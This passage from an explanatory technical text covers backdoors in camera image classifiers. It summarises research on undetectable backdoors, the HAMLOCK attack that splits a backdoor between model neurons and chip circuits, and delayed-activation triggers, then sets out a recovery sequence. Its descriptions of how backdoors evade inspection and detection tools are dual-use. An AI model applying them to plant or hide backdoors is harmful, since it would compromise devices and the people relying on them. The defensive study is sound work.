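A backdoor can also be in the network's structure. DeepPayload, the attack on Android apps described earlier, added a branch that recognises a trigger. If an attacker has done this to a camera, copying the original weights back into the altered network leaves the branch in place. The company has to restore the complete model file, and even that fails if the branch was already there when the company signed the file.

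### Undetectable backdoors

Inspecting its oldest copy may not tell a company whether that copy can be trusted. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models, no efficient inspection can work, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

One backdoor method works on any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature and, if it is, overrides the classifier. Without the secret key, no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector who can read the network might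 spot the added circuit.

The other result holds even when the inspector can see every weight and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a single hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training exactly but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction for a single hidden layer of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

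No one has proved these hardness assumptions, and neither of the constructions that hide the weights covers the deep convolutional networks on most cameras. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that are more effective than the backdoor's own. The owner therefore gains no special power from the backdoor, even though it is undetectable.

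Their own construction gives the owner a provable advantage in deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. But the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which differs from what a yellow square does.

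*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to those in ordinary cameras. The attack adds a faint sparse pattern to the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier and covers it with random noise. Distinguishing this model from a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a vision transformer. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the tests, which a buyer who knew the original score might notice. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some settings, but not reliably.

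These hardness results describe how difficult detection becomes as layers grow, so they don't show how long detection would take for a particular ResNet-18. They also assume that the inspector has no clean version of the same file. A company that kept one could detect any of these changes with a single hash comparison. The results matter when the oldest copy came from an outside supplier, because the company may be unable to verify that it was ever clean.

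Most of the poisoning attacks in the earlier experiments lack this cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that the attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to recognise it too. Kaneko's experiments used language models. The argument also applies to image models, but the defender needs representative examples with and without the trigger, and a camera company that has just discovered an attack may have only a few.

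Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that one can remove a backdoor without finding it if the task's correct labels have a suitable mathematical structure. There seems to be little reason to expect that "person" and "empty" have such a structure.

### HAMLOCK and malicious chips

The guarantee at the start of this section assumes that the chip has not been tampered with. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that breaks this assumption by splitting a backdoor between the model and the hardware.

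The attacker changes up to three neurons so that they produce unusually large values when the trigger appears. The model itself still classifies the image correctly, but a small circuit on the chip monitors those neurons, and when their values are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The first circuit needs very little computation because floating-point numbers store their exponent separately (2 for values from 4 up to 8, 5 for values from 32 up to 64), so it can compare just the exponent with a threshold.

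In tests of image classifiers on four datasets, the one-neuron version had a success rate of 100% with the malicious circuits, and the three-neuron version 93% to 100%. Without the circuits, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen class for at most 0.6% of triggered images. Two standard tools for detecting backdoored models found nothing, because the backdoor depends on the circuits. Fine-tuning didn't weaken the one-neuron attack.

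The effect of restoring a trusted copy depends on where the altered neurons came from. If the company downloaded a network that already contained them, its trusted copy contains them too, and even a perfect restoration leaves the attack working. If the chip's manufacturer altered a clean model, restoring the original weights should remove the signal that activates the circuit, but the circuit would remain, and another altered model could activate it. A manufacturer that controls the loading software could also alter the weights again, and Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible for the customer to verify the weights on the finished hardware.

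The circuits increased the chip's area by at most 0.1% and its power use by at most 3.4%, according to estimates from chip-design software. Normal manufacturing variation could hide increases this small. The tested design reads 32-bit floating-point values, so an attacker would have to adapt it for a camera that uses eight-bit arithmetic. The attack also requires a corrupt designer or manufacturer, so most burglars could not carry it out.

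The circuit can also wait for a set number of inferences before activating, so a restored camera could pass every test and fail months later. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, who helped design the attack, recommends inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. A company could also run the same signed file on a chip from an unrelated supplier and compare the outputs, though this would reveal the attack only if the test images contained the trigger.

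### What no restoration can undo

If an attacker has reconstructed a customer's photograph from a gradient, restoring the model's earlier weights does not undo the loss of privacy, because the attacker still has the photograph. The company can stop further leaks, delete stored updates it no longer needs and tell the people affected.

Restoring a clean model also doesn't correct past decisions. If a camera labelled a frame showing a burglar "empty" in March, restoring a clean model in June doesn't send the missed alert. The company may be able to find such errors if it has kept the footage. Suppose version 5 labelled 200,000 stored frames "empty" and the restored version 2 labels 300 of them "person". Staff can review those 300 frames. Some will be mistakes by version 2, which is less accurate, but the missed burglar may be among them.

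The damage may have spread to other systems. If the company used version 4 to label new images or as the teacher for a smaller model, those labels and that model also need checking.

Restoring a trusted copy also leaves the attacker's way in open. If the poisoned snow scenes are still in the collection, the next training run can reintroduce the backdoor. If a malicious client still participates in federated learning under plain averaging, a single scaled-up update could replace the restored model in one round. An intruder who still has access to the update server can wait until the company finishes its repair and then tamper with the model again.

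### The order of recovery

The steps of a recovery depend on one another, so their order matters. A sound sequence for the doorstep cameras would be:

1. **Isolate.** The company stops federated training, model updates and automatic decisions that depend on the suspect model. The cameras can keep recording, with a simple motion alert in place of the classifier.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Investigators copy the contents of memory before anyone restarts a camera, then the stored model, logs, training images and client updates. Restoring first would overwrite much of this. The copies need strict access controls, because the client updates can reveal private images.
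3. **Close the entry.** The company removes the malicious clients or images, repairs the flaw the attacker used and revokes any stolen keys. If it can't find the entry point, it should assume that the attacker can return and rebuild the affected servers from clean software.
4. **Verify the copy.** Staff choose a version from before the poison entered and check its signature, hashes and training records on a machine the attacker never controlled. They check the quantised file itself, along with the label list and preprocessing settings.
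5. **Restore.** The company reissues the chosen version with a new sequence number and installs it on a few cameras before the rest. Each camera checks the file just before loading it and the weights once they are in memory. Cameras that have learned from their own images also need their local changes removed, or those changes could carry the poison forward.
6. **Test.** The restored cameras first process a fixed set of images, and their scores should match the recorded ones apart from small numerical differences. The company then measures accuracy on recent images and tries adversarial ones, including any known trigger, on the real hardware. If none of 300 varied pictures with the trigger produces the attacker's label, the company can be 95% confident that the attack success rate on such pictures is below about 1%. That result doesn't cover triggers it hasn't thought of.
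7. **Monitor.** Cameras keep checking their weights and report the results to a system that an intruder on the camera can't edit. Staff watch for changes in the mix of predictions and regularly repeat the trigger tests, since a hidden backdoor may be set to wait. They should keep the preserved evidence during this period, because a later failure could show that the poison entered earlier than they thought.
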